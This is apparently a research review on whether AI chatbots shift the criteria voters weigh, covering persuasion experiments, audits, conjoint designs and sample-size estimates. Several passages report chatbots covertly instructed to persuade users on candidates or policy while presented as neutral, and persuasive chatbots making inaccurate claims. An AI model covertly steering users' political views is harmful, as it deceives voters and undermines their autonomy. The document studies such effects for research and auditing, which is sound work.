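Ignoring a party's chance of winning seats can harm even a voter who cares only about policy. Suppose such a voter has a match score of 0.9 with a small party and 0.7 with a large one. The small party has a 10 per cent chance of passing the threshold for seats, and the large one is certain to pass it. Multiplying each score by the party's chance of passing gives 0.09 for the small party and 0.7 for the large one. A recommendation based on policy alone would pick the small party. Voters who want to show support for a cause, or to help a small party grow, may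 reasonably accept that.

Including a party's chance of winning among the criteria also has drawbacks. A chatbot that lists parties that are not running is a poor guide to who might win, and one that relies on polls will steer people away from new parties before voters have had time to consider them. Tisza, for example, was a new party not long before it won.

Simon recommends that chatbots direct people who ask about elections to official sites or trusted voting advice tools. Those tools also usually leave out tactical voting and local candidates, but their users see every statement behind the result and can look up how the site calculated it. They can therefore tell that the percentage measures agreement on policy and decide how much that should count. A chatbot asked whom to vote for may name a party without indicating what its answer left out.

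## Does talking to an AI change what voters weigh?

To find out whether AI changes voters' criteria, researchers would have to measure how much weight people give each criterion before and after using it. The main experiments so far have instead measured whether conversations with chatbots change people's preferences, opinions or knowledge. One came closest because it randomly assigned people to discuss either policy or personality.

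### Policy conversations and personality conversations

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate in one of three national elections. The American experiment had 2,306 participants and ran from late August to early November 2024. Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump). Half of them, chosen at random, then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, while the rest picked the personal characteristic that mattered most from a list that included integrity, competence and charisma.

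Participants explained their choice in writing and exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. A second random assignment determined whether the chatbot argued for Harris or Trump. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed only afterwards that it had tried to persuade them.

People who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. This gap combines movement in both directions, so each chatbot moved people by less than that on average. The supplement to the article gives the coefficients needed to work out the gap for each kind of conversation:

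gap = 2.88 + 0.93 × topic,

where topic is about 1 for policy and about −1 for personality. The table applies the same calculation to the participants' answers on how they would vote if the election were held that day.

| Gap between the two chatbots' groups | After talking about policy | After talking about personality |
|---|---|---|
| Preference on the 0–100 scale | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Share who would vote for Harris | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
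| Share who would vote for Trump | 2.5 points | 1.9 points |

The evidence that policy worked better is moderate. If the topic made no difference, a gap on the preference scale as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance about 35 times in 1,000. When Lin and colleagues left out 65 people who had failed an attention check, this rose to 66 times in 1,000. The result still passed their correction for testing many outcomes. The differences in the two voting rows could easily be due to chance.

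The Canadian experiment (1,530 people) and the Polish one (2,118) had only policy conversations, so they cannot show whether policy persuades better than personality. Their effects were much larger, with gaps of about 10 points in each country. The researchers varied how the chatbots argued. When they told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap fell to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, telling the chatbot not to tailor its arguments to the participant made no significant difference.

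Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) treats these findings as one, describing "facts and evidence, such as discussions about policy" as more compelling than talk of personality. But the comparison of topics and the test of facts came from different experiments.

The American effect faded but may not have vanished. More than a month later, 84 per cent of participants responded to a follow-up. People who had shifted during the conversation had kept about a third of the change, or a quarter assuming that everyone who didn't respond had returned to their old view. This estimate tracks individuals and relies on a correlation. In a direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups, about 26 per cent of the original gap remained, which is less than 1 point and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues argue that the follow-up had too few people to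 detect an effect that small.

### Why this does not show that policy gained weight

In the weighted-sum model, a conversation can raise a candidate's score by changing a rating or a weight. Suppose a voter gives policy a weight of 0.4 and personality 0.6. A policy conversation that raises the voter's rating of Harris on policy by 0.10 adds 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 to Harris's score. A personality conversation that raises the voter's rating of her personality by 0.05 adds 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The policy conversation is more persuasive, even though this voter cares more about personality and neither weight has changed.

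The ratings could well have changed by different amounts. A chatbot can look up a tax plan, but it can find less about whether someone is humble. People may also have already made up their minds about the candidates' characters. The researchers suggest that more information moved Americans less than it moved Canadians and Poles because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Opinions of character may be especially hard to change, since Americans' comments on candidates' personal qualities increasingly follow party lines.

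The Canadian and Polish experiments suggest that the conversations worked mostly by changing how participants rated the candidates, rather than by priming an issue. The chatbots told not to use facts still spent three rounds on the issue the participant cared about most, so they brought it to mind much as the others did. If priming were the main cause, removing the facts should have made little difference, but it removed more than half of the effect. The instruction also banned reasoning and counter-evidence, and one of the journal's reviewers called it "extremely lobotomizing" in the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. But losing arguments of any kind should mostly affect what people believe about the candidates.

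The policy and personality conversations also overlapped. All the American chatbots had the same basic instructions, to focus on the candidate's "qualifications, policies, and vision for the future". One therefore argued for Trump's competence by citing his tax reforms and job creation, and another argued for Harris's consistency by citing her commitment to healthcare and immigration reform. The list of policy issues included "leadership style". Separating policy and personality more cleanly might have produced a larger difference, or a smaller one if the personality conversations worked because of their policy content.

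Before the conversation, the researchers asked participants to rate how important a candidate's policies and personality were to them, on a scale of 0 to 100. They didn't ask again afterwards, which would have given a direct but rough measure of whether the conversation had changed those weights. Participants had also chosen the issue or trait that already mattered most to them, so its weight had little room to grow.

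### Chatbots that supply more facts

A companion study in *Science*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and more than 91,000 conversations. The chatbots that gave the most information were the most persuasive and also made the most errors (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Training a model to persuade made it up to 50 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

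Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, who worked on both studies, as saying "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The results from the three elections support this. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries but were no more persuasive. In the American experiment, messages about policy were more accurate than messages about personality (by about 8 points out of 100 in the chatbot's first reply), but the researchers found no link between accuracy and persuasion.

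A voter who puts most weight on policy will still choose badly if the AI gets the candidates' policies wrong. A chatbot with many facts about one criterion can also move that voter further than a chatbot with few facts about another. The *Science* study dealt with opinions on issues, so it does not show how this would affect choices between candidates.

People who look up political issues with a chatbot do not seem to end up misinformed. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports randomised trials that the British government's AI Security Institute ran with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these subjects, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly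 the same amount in both groups. This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

The effect on voters' criteria would therefore depend on what the chatbot replaces. Someone who switches from searching to a chatbot would probably know about as much about policy as before. Someone who would otherwise have seen only a candidate's friendly talk show interview might learn far more about policy, and so be able to judge the candidate on it. Both are inferences, because the trials tested knowledge of issues and included nothing about candidates.

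In a separate survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election, AISI found that 32 per cent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. This is higher than Van Green's figure for the 2026 American elections, but the questions were different.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when people use a chatbot for whatever they like, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built an assistant with web search and voice input, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

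For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version of the assistant that had been secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the ordinary assistant. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

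Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that is a shift of about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, compared with 21 points after the open conversation. The hidden arguments appeared in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw one. Those who did changed their opinions much less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because the assistant typically spent about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People with the altered assistant were more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it.

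The researchers had tried to make persuasion easy. They picked a subject on which few people have firm views, paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added conversation prompts about the economy. But their instruction was restrained, and a company willing to train a model for persuasion might achieve more. The experiment also shows little about whether chatbots change the criteria voters use. Those criteria could change even if no company slips politics into other conversations, because any answer to a voter's question about a candidate includes some criteria and leaves out others, whether or not anyone intended to influence the voter.

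Such questions are rare as a share of all conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. At the first rate, five people who each had 40 conversations in a month would have about one election conversation among them. A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of users.

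By a rough calculation, chatbots could have moved only a small share of votes in this way. Suppose the 8 per cent of American adults who used them for information about the midterms had all used one as persuasive as those in the 2024 experiment, and all the chatbots had argued for the same side. With a 3-point gap in vote choice, the result among all adults would differ by 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 points from an election in which every chatbot had argued for the other side. Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to back a candidate, so the real effect was probably smaller. A change in criteria could also help a candidate with some voters and hurt the same candidate with others, which would change the result even less.

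### Criteria that AI might amplify or suppress

If AI changes what voters weigh, the most likely reason is the content of its answers. The table lists criteria that AI might make more or less prominent. "Observed" means that tests of AI answers showed the pattern, "inferred" means that it follows from something they showed, and "speculative" means that nobody has tested it directly. These labels apply only to AI's answers. Nobody has yet observed AI changing how much weight voters give to any of these criteria.

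| Criterion | Likely effect of AI answers | Evidence | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy match | Amplified | Observed, when users state their policy views | Voters who ask about character |
| Documented record | Amplified | Inferred | Newcomers who publish detailed material for chatbots |
| Online prominence | Amplified | Inferred | Official candidate lists, or documents that voters upload |
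| Looks | Suppressed | Inferred | Answers that include photographs or video |
| Voice | Suppressed | Inferred | Answers that play recordings of the candidates |
| Warmth | Suppressed | Speculative | Voters who ask about character, or answers adapted to voters who value it |
| Local ties | Suppressed | Speculative | Answers that use the voter's location and local news |
| Chance of winning | Suppressed in some tests, amplified in others | Observed in both directions | The wording of the question |

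Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini's recommendations to German voters mostly agreed with a policy-only calculation, but they had given it only policy information. Part of the emphasis on policy comes from voters. Most Americans who used chatbots for information on the 2026 elections wanted to know candidates' positions, so some of them may have cared most about policy before they asked. Asking more about character might not fully reverse this emphasis, because a chatbot may answer with policy, as the one arguing for Trump's competence did.

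Chatbots have more written material to draw on for people who have held office. In two sample messages from the Polish experiment, the chatbot arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski cited his work as mayor of Warsaw, while the one arguing for his rival, Karol Nawrocki, described values and a platform in general terms. These messages are only an illustration, and the pro-Nawrocki chatbots were about as persuasive overall. A newcomer could reduce the disadvantage by publishing detailed plans and evidence of past work outside politics.

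Online prominence may explain why chatbots left some American candidates off their lists and favoured Japan's Communist Party, though neither case proves it. If campaigns write for chatbots, a little-known candidate with a clear website might catch up with a famous one, but a rich campaign can publish far more. Velez and colleagues think slanted sources could have larger effects than the hidden instruction they tested.

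Photographs on a ballot paper were enough to win votes for better-looking candidates, so voters who read only text miss a cue that can influence their choice. But AI reduces the influence of looks only for people who use it instead of television and social media. The voters most swayed by appearance know little about politics, and undecided voters were less likely than others to expect to use a chatbot. AI summaries in search results may reach more of these voters.

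Voice assistants would bring back the advantage of a deep or pleasant voice only if they played recordings of the candidates, because an assistant that reads out a summary uses the same voice for all of them. Video assistants would likewise bring back the advantage of good looks only if they showed the candidates. Developers would then have to choose the clips, as television producers once did.

A written summary can lose some of a politician's manner, as the softened wording of German parties suggests. But models do have information about warmth, since they often linked Harris with the word "compassionate" in 2024. An assistant that remembers past conversations might give voters different criteria for the same election, mentioning kindness to those who have shown they value it and only policy to those who never bring it up.

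Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which agrees with the Polish result. But the tailored messages in those experiments argued for a fixed position, so the experiments did not test whether a chatbot that favours no candidate, but adapts its choice of criteria to the voter, would change what voters compare.

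A candidate's local reputation often rests on things few people write down, such as years of turning up to meetings. Chatbots may miss them, especially where local newspapers have closed or block AI companies. If so, party might count for more with voters, as Moskowitz found in places with less local television coverage. An assistant that knows where the voter lives and can read the local press could have the opposite effect.

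**Chance of winning.** Chatbots mostly ignored tactical voting in Hungary, but some in Brazil ranked the candidates by their chances. A chatbot's instructions can also lead it to bring up a candidate's chances. In the Polish experiment, a participant who cared about immigration seems to have preferred Grzegorz Braun, who had less support than Nawrocki. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot replied that Braun might hold similar views but lacked the backing to act on them, and urged the participant not to waste the vote. Poland elects its president in two rounds, so the participant could have voted for Braun first and for Nawrocki two weeks later, as long as Nawrocki reached the runoff.

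## How could a shift in criteria be measured?

Auditors have recorded what chatbots write about candidates and which parties they recommend, but nobody has measured whether chatbots change how voters weigh their criteria. These are three different quantities:

- the *mention rate*, the share of an AI's answers that bring up a given criterion, such as integrity
- the *recommendation weight*, how much a given difference on one criterion changes which candidate the AI recommends
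- the *voter shift*, the change in voters' own criterion weights that results from using the AI

The mention rate is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor guide to the recommendation weight, because the criteria a chatbot mentions may not be the ones it uses. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 language models choose between hotels and give their reasons. The reasons only partly matched what influenced the choices, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). The models often cited a hotel's brand, which had almost no influence, and didn't mention its place in the list, which did influence them.

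The weight a chatbot's recommendation gives to a criterion doesn't measure how much voters' own criteria have shifted either. A voter can copy the recommendation, and so vote by its weights that day, without adopting them. Another may reject the recommendation but come away thinking that a candidate's record matters more than they had realised.

AI models also make trade-offs differently from people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that ratings, prices and nudges often influenced AI shopping agents three to ten times as much as they influenced people facing the same choices. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as stand-ins for the participants in six published experiments, two of them about women in politics. Each simulated participant was given a real participant's demographic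 details and options. The models sometimes predicted the direction of an effect correctly but did badly on its size and on differences between groups, even though their training data may have included the published results. Researchers therefore need to study voters themselves to measure changes in how much weight they give each criterion.

### Counting the criteria in AI answers

An audit of mention rates should begin with questions that voters actually ask. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot, gave the picture to Claude and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Her question mentions no criterion, so any criteria in the answer come from the chatbot. In one of their questions, Cen and colleagues ask which candidate is the most trustworthy, which already brings up integrity. An audit made up of questions like that would find that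 chatbots talk about integrity constantly, because the questions prompt them to.

The mix of questions therefore matters as much as the answers. Suppose that 70 per cent of voters' questions are about policy and 30 per cent are open, like Taylor's. If 5 per cent of answers to policy questions mention integrity, and 40 per cent of answers to open ones do, the overall mention rate is

(0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × 40) = 15.5 per cent.

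An audit that asked equal numbers of both kinds of question would report 22.5 per cent. Researchers could estimate the actual mix by asking voters to share their chat histories. They also have to allow for how people use each service. Damião and colleagues did this by writing longer, conversational questions for chatbots and short, direct ones for search engines.

Next, the auditors have to choose which systems to test. Consumer apps are closest to what voters see, but they are hard to question on a large scale. Cen and colleagues had more than 12,000 questions, and each app limited how many they could ask. The apps also adapted to past chats, so a clean test would have required new accounts every day. The researchers used APIs instead, and still spent $33,482 on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. A smaller audit can use the apps. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of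 Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations through their ordinary interfaces twice a day for 30 days, opening a new temporary chat each time.

Auditors should ask each question several times because the answers vary. Vasilyev had the chatbots score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. When the same chatbot scored the same list twice in a row, its scores differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Scores from different chatbots on the same day mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, most likely because Vasilyev changed the order of the list each day. An auditor who asked each chatbot only once could mistake some of the variation in each chatbot's answers for a real difference between chatbots.

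Repetition also narrows the margin of error. If 30 per cent of a chatbot's answers mention integrity, an estimate from 100 independent answers has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, and one from 400 answers has a margin of about 4.5. Asking a hundred questions once each is more informative than asking one question a hundred times, so a good audit uses many questions and repeats each a few times.

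An audit that runs for months also needs control questions. Cen and colleagues included 158 questions whose answers should not depend on the news, such as ones about a candidate's career before 2024, and 32 from standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and medicine. If answers about the candidates change but answers to the control questions don't, the news is a likely cause. If both change, the developer has probably altered the system. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October 2024, as OpenAI switched that name to a different version of the model. Answers from several Claude and GPT models also shifted on 3 September, for no known reason.

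Finally, someone has to code which criteria each answer mentions. Two people can code the same few hundred answers from written definitions, settle their disagreements, and then check whether a language model can code the rest as reliably. The definitions matter because criteria overlap. "She balanced the city's budget" could count as past performance, competence or both. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) describes this problem in a respected database of party manifestos. The database's "Economic Goals" category covers only statements that don't fit a more specific category, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it. The models Attia and Chudziak tested kept rating the category a core priority for such parties.

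Attia and Chudziak also had each model write its normal answer and then add a final line giving its verdict in a fixed format that a simple program can read. The models followed that instruction 96.7 per cent of the time. The method would suit questions like which candidate a chatbot recommends. It would work less well for criteria, because a model that lists its criteria is giving reasons for its answer, and the hotel experiment showed that such reasons can be misleading.

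Answers should also run to their natural length. To save money, Cen and colleagues cut responses off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Many of the models with web access used that space to restate the question and never finished answering. With such a cutoff, an audit of mention rates would undercount any criterion that usually comes near the end.

### How much the wording matters

In Cen and colleagues' audit, someone who asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about healthcare and said "I am a Democrat" got an answer that began with the Democrats' aim of wider and more affordable access. With "I am a Republican", the answer turned to Republican priorities such as less government involvement, lower costs and more choice. Both answers made much the same points, but the order and emphasis differed. Counting mentions would miss that, so auditors should also record which criterion comes first and how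 many words it gets.

The form of a question can change how accurately models answer it. Attia and Chudziak asked seven models about eight Japanese and South Korean parties and checked the answers against the manifesto database. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58 per cent of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored 22 per cent. When asked to rate one party's emphasis on an issue on a four-step scale, they were right only 22 per cent of the time, while always choosing the lowest step would have scored 38 per cent.

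When the prompt included the correct levels, accuracy on that task rose to about 96 per cent. The models could use the scale but could not reliably supply the levels themselves. A voter who asks for a comparison may therefore get better information than one who asks about each party in turn, and an audit that uses only one type of question could rate the same model as accurate or inaccurate, depending on the type.

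### Isolating one component with TRACE

A chatbot's answer depends on the model, its hidden instructions, the pages it finds and anything it remembers about the user. When two voters get different answers, researchers can't determine which of these caused the difference by auditing the finished product. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built TRACE, a software framework that runs a language model and lets the researcher change its instructions, tools or memories one at a time while keeping the others fixed.

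Hagar used it to test the effect of memory. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterms, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question the search tool returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Some runs had no memory of the user, and others had one or two sentences, for example that the user was a Republican or liked to read a particular publisher. Each model answered each question ten times under each of ten memory conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials. Every run with a memory had a matching run without one, with the articles in the same order, so that only the memory differed.

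A memory that the user liked a publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three sources in the answer by 33 to 39 percentage points. When the favourite was right-leaning, its chance rose from 8 to 58 per cent with GPT-6 Luna. As a check, Hagar also told the models that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. This had no detectable effect, so the content of the memory must have mattered, not just the presence of one.

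The memory that the user was a Republican had a smaller effect. Hagar scored the first three sources from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning), and this memory raised the average by 0.125. Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one raises the score by 0.67, so the increase is equivalent to one such replacement in about every five answers. The memory that the user was a Democrat lowered the average by 0.035, which could be chance. A memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media made the models cite the misleading article 6.3 percentage points more often on average, but the effect varied widely between developers. Claude Opus 5.5's citation rate rose from 24 to 54 per cent, and none of the OpenAI models ever cited the article.

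Hagar's design, which measured sources, would also work for criteria. A researcher could give the models fixed pages on two candidates' policies, records and characters, add a memory that the user values honesty in politicians, and count how often the answers mention integrity with and without that memory. TRACE can show that a stored preference can change answers, but it doesn't reproduce ChatGPT or any other commercial product. Researchers would then have to test the real product to measure the size of the effect there.

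### Finding out what moves a recommendation

Asking a model to choose between real politicians can reveal a lean but not the reason for it. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (Ricciuti, 2025) had four models vote 100 times in each of ten invented contests between a left-wing and a right-wing European politician, swapping the order of the names half the time. The models mostly chose the left-wing politician. But Olaf Scholz and Friedrich Merz, the German pair, differ in party, policy, experience and fame, so the votes can't show which of these the models responded to. Refusals were also uneven, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet declining to choose 94 times in the French contest and once in the German one.

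A conjoint experiment avoids this by inventing candidates and varying their attributes at random. The usual result is the *average marginal component effect*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the chance that a profile is chosen when one attribute changes and the others stay the same. The average covers all combinations of the other attributes in the experiment.

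In this invented example, a researcher describes a voter's policy views to a chatbot and shows it many pairs of candidates. Each candidate agrees with the voter on either eight or four of ten issues, and has either a clean record or a past fine for breaking campaign spending rules. The table gives the share of appearances in which the chatbot recommended each type of candidate.

| | Clean record | Past fine | Effect of a clean record |
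|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on eight issues | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| Agrees on four issues | 45% | 20% | 25 points |
| Effect of closer agreement | 40 points | 30 points | |

The effect of closer agreement is 35 points, the average of 40 and 30, and the effect of a clean record is 30 points, the average of 35 and 25. Policy seems to count for slightly more than integrity, but only for these particular differences. If the researcher replaced the fine with a conviction for bribery, the effect of a clean record would probably grow, even if the chatbot gave integrity no more weight than before, because an effect combines the weight with the size of the difference. Researchers can therefore compare effects between two chatbots, or between two dates, only if the profiles are the same.

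The hotel experiment is a good template. Baig and colleagues gave each model 3,024 sets of five hotels and randomly varied seven attributes and the order of the list. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30. Management replies to guest reviews made no difference. Being first in the list was worth about $12 a night on average, although one model was far more sensitive to position than the others. The equivalent in an election would be a candidate who benefits from a surname near the start of the alphabet.

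They also checked whether the results depended on incidental details of the setup by reversing the order of the lines describing each hotel, asking for the reason before the choice instead of after it, and rewriting the descriptions as web search results. A test of voting advice would need the same checks, as well as a rule for handling refusals, since dropping them would limit the results to cases where the chatbot made a choice.

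Invented candidates have no reputation or websites, so the experiment would miss any advantage from being easy to find online. Auditors could instead alter search results about real candidates, as long as the altered pages stayed inside the experiment. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used a similar method for shopping. It showed AI agents eight products on an imitation shopping page, shuffled their positions, added labels such as "Sponsored" at random, and slightly altered prices and ratings.

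### Measuring a change in voters

To measure a shift in voters' criteria, researchers could randomly assign voters to use a chatbot, use an ordinary search engine, or look up nothing, and then give everyone the same conjoint task. Most Americans now see AI summaries in their search results, so the search group would need a version without them. Some people assigned to look up nothing will ask a chatbot anyway, so the researchers should record what everyone used.

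In one such task, from *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), participants compared two invented presidential candidates in a table and chose the one they preferred. They did this six times. Different groups saw between two and ten attributes, from gender and age alone to a list that included tax policy, religion and military service. People who see ten attributes may pay less attention to each, so every group in a chatbot experiment should see the same number.

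The chatbot may have taught participants about the real candidates in their district, but it can't have taught them anything about invented ones. So if participants who used it give more weight to policy when choosing between invented candidates, learning about the candidates can't explain the difference. Druckman, by contrast, had to infer weights from participants' ratings of Kennedy and Nixon.

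Suppose that closer policy agreement raises the chance of choosing a candidate by 28 points among people who looked up nothing, 31 among those who searched and 34 among those who used the chatbot. The total effect of using the chatbot is then 6 points, of which 3 come from looking up political information at all and 3 are specific to the chatbot.

The researchers also have to decide which traits to vary and how. Aaldering, Ferreira Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Leader Effects in an Era of Negative Politics*, described an invented candidate's competence, leadership, integrity and empathy to American voters in either positive or negative terms. The negative descriptions influenced voters most, and surveys about real politicians in the United States, the Netherlands, France and Germany gave similar results. A conjoint task whose candidates range only from decent to excellent would therefore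 underestimate how much character matters, so each trait needs a bad, a neutral and a good version. In the study, party loyalty and political dissatisfaction also affected how strongly bad traits changed people's ratings of the candidate, but not their vote choices, so participants should both rate the candidates and choose between them.

A cheaper option is to ask people how important policy and personality are to them both before and after the conversation (Lin and colleagues asked only before). But people may not know how much each one affects their vote, and they may have learned from the chatbot which answer sounds respectable.

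### How many people it would take

A shift of a few points is hard to detect because it is a difference between two effects, and each effect has its own margin of error. In a choice between two candidates, half of all profiles win. If an attribute has two levels and n profiles in a group, the standard error of its effect is about √(1/n), and the standard error of the difference between two groups is about √(2/n). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

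n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)².

The table assumes that each person makes five choices between two candidates and so judges ten profiles.

| Difference to detect | Profiles per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 6,300 | about 630 |
| 3 points | about 17,400 | about 1,740 |
| 2 points | about 39,000 | about 3,900 |

These figures are minimums. Ten profiles judged by one person are less informative than ten judged by different people, because someone who cares unusually strongly about honesty will do so in every choice. If the correlation within each person is 0.05, this *clustering* inflates the variance by 45 per cent and raises the number of people needed from 630 to about 910. An attribute with four levels needs twice as many profiles as one with two, because only half of them show the two levels being compared. If only 60 per cent of the chatbot group use the chatbot, a true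 effect of 5 points shrinks to 3 across the group, and the study needs nearly three times as many people.

Testing several attributes adds to the problem. If a study tests seven attributes and none has really shifted, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. Researchers can correct for this, as Baig et al. and Hagar did, or name one main attribute in advance.

Nobody knows how big a shift to expect. The nearest comparison is the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which about seven weeks of X's ranked feed raised the share of users who prioritised Republican issues by 4.7 points. If an afternoon with a chatbot has a much smaller effect, a study with 630 people in each group would probably not detect it, and researchers could easily mistake that for evidence that chatbots have no effect. A conjoint experiment on a model avoids this problem because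 a program can present thousands of choices to a chatbot overnight.

### Lenz's panel test

Experiments last hours or weeks, so researchers need panel surveys to follow voters through a whole campaign. They must also address Lenz's objection that voters often adopt the policy views of a candidate they already support.

In an invented example, 100 voters support a new railway and 100 oppose it. Before the campaign, candidate X, who supports the railway, has the votes of 55 supporters and 45 opponents, a gap of 10. During the campaign, many voters ask chatbots about the railway. Afterwards, X has the votes of 65 supporters and 35 opponents, a gap of 30.

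There are two explanations. In the first, priming, nobody's opinion of the railway changed, but people came to care more about it, and ten voters on each side of the issue switched candidates. In the second, nobody switched candidates, but ten of X's voters who had opposed the railway came to support it, and ten of the other candidate's voters who had supported it came to oppose it. A survey taken after the campaign would show the same gap of 30 in both cases.

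| | Gap before the campaign | Gap afterwards, by current opinion | Gap afterwards, by original opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters came to care more about the railway | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Voters adopted their candidate's opinion | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The last column shows Lenz's test, which groups voters by the opinion they held before the campaign. If the gap has grown, the issue has gained weight. If it is still 10, voters have changed their opinions to fit their vote. Researchers running a panel study on AI would therefore have to ask people about policy before they start using chatbots for the election. The researchers should also ask which candidate supports the railway, because voters can adopt their candidate's position only after learning what it is.

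The test can miss real priming. Many people answer policy questions carelessly or change their answers between interviews, so a single early answer is a noisy measure of what they thought, and the noise makes the gap look smaller. Interviewing people twice before the campaign reduces this problem. The panel should also keep people with no settled party choice, since Matthews found priming once he included them. If Tesler is right that attention primes settled attitudes and changes loosely held ones, researchers should ask about both an old dispute, such as abortion, and a new one, such as the railway.

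The same problem can affect the conjoint task. If a chatbot persuades a voter to support the railway but the researcher calculates policy agreement from the voter's old opinion, the voter will seem to care less about policy than before. Participants should therefore state their policy views before and after using the chatbot, so the researcher can calculate agreement from each set of views.

### What a randomised experiment leaves out

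Experiments that assign people to a chatbot measure its average effect on all participants, including many who would never have asked one about politics. People who choose to ask may respond differently. Researchers could ask participants where they would normally look for information before assigning them at random, then estimate the effect separately for those who would have chosen the chatbot. This would be expensive because researchers would have to screen many people. If only 8 per cent of adults use chatbots for election information, as Van Green found for the 2026 midterms, they would need to screen nearly 16,000 people to find 630 users for each of two groups.

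Random assignment also has to stay intact in practice. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 750 people discussed politics with a language model and 250 answered neutral political questions in writing. The researchers worried that people would drop out at different rates because the tasks were so different. The groups also took part at different times, with 300 of the chatbot group finished by 19 May 2024 and most of the comparison group taking part on 6 and 7 June. Donald Trump was criminally convicted on 30 May, so some differences between the groups could reflect the news.

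The chatbot may change during the study. Vasilyev found three changes in a month that left little or no trace in the interface. On six days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date than usual for the end of its training data, and its scores changed on exactly those days. A two-month trial could combine the effects of several versions under one name. Researchers can reduce this problem by saving every answer participants receive and asking the chatbot the same control questions each day.

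Experiments on voters also keep the campaign fixed. If candidates start writing their websites for chatbots, or parties start choosing nominees who do well in AI answers, the election changes even for people who never use AI. Comparing users with non-users would then miss part of the effect. Researchers could partly address this by offering a randomly chosen half of a group of first-time local candidates help with publishing detailed policy pages, then checking whether chatbots say more about them and whether they win more votes than the other half. To track slower changes, researchers could archive candidates' websites and record the backgrounds of party nominees.

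### Why the baseline has to come first

A long-term study would compare how voters' weights change among people who take up AI and among people who don't:

effect of AI = change among new users − change among non-users.

Suppose the effect of closer policy agreement rises from 30 to 36 points among people who start using chatbots for politics, and from 28 to 31 among those who don't. The estimated effect of chatbot use is then 6 − 3 = 3 points. A researcher who collected data only after the change would compare 36 with 31 and might attribute all 5 points to AI, although 2 were there from the start. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. Several rounds of interviews before people start using AI would help to check this.

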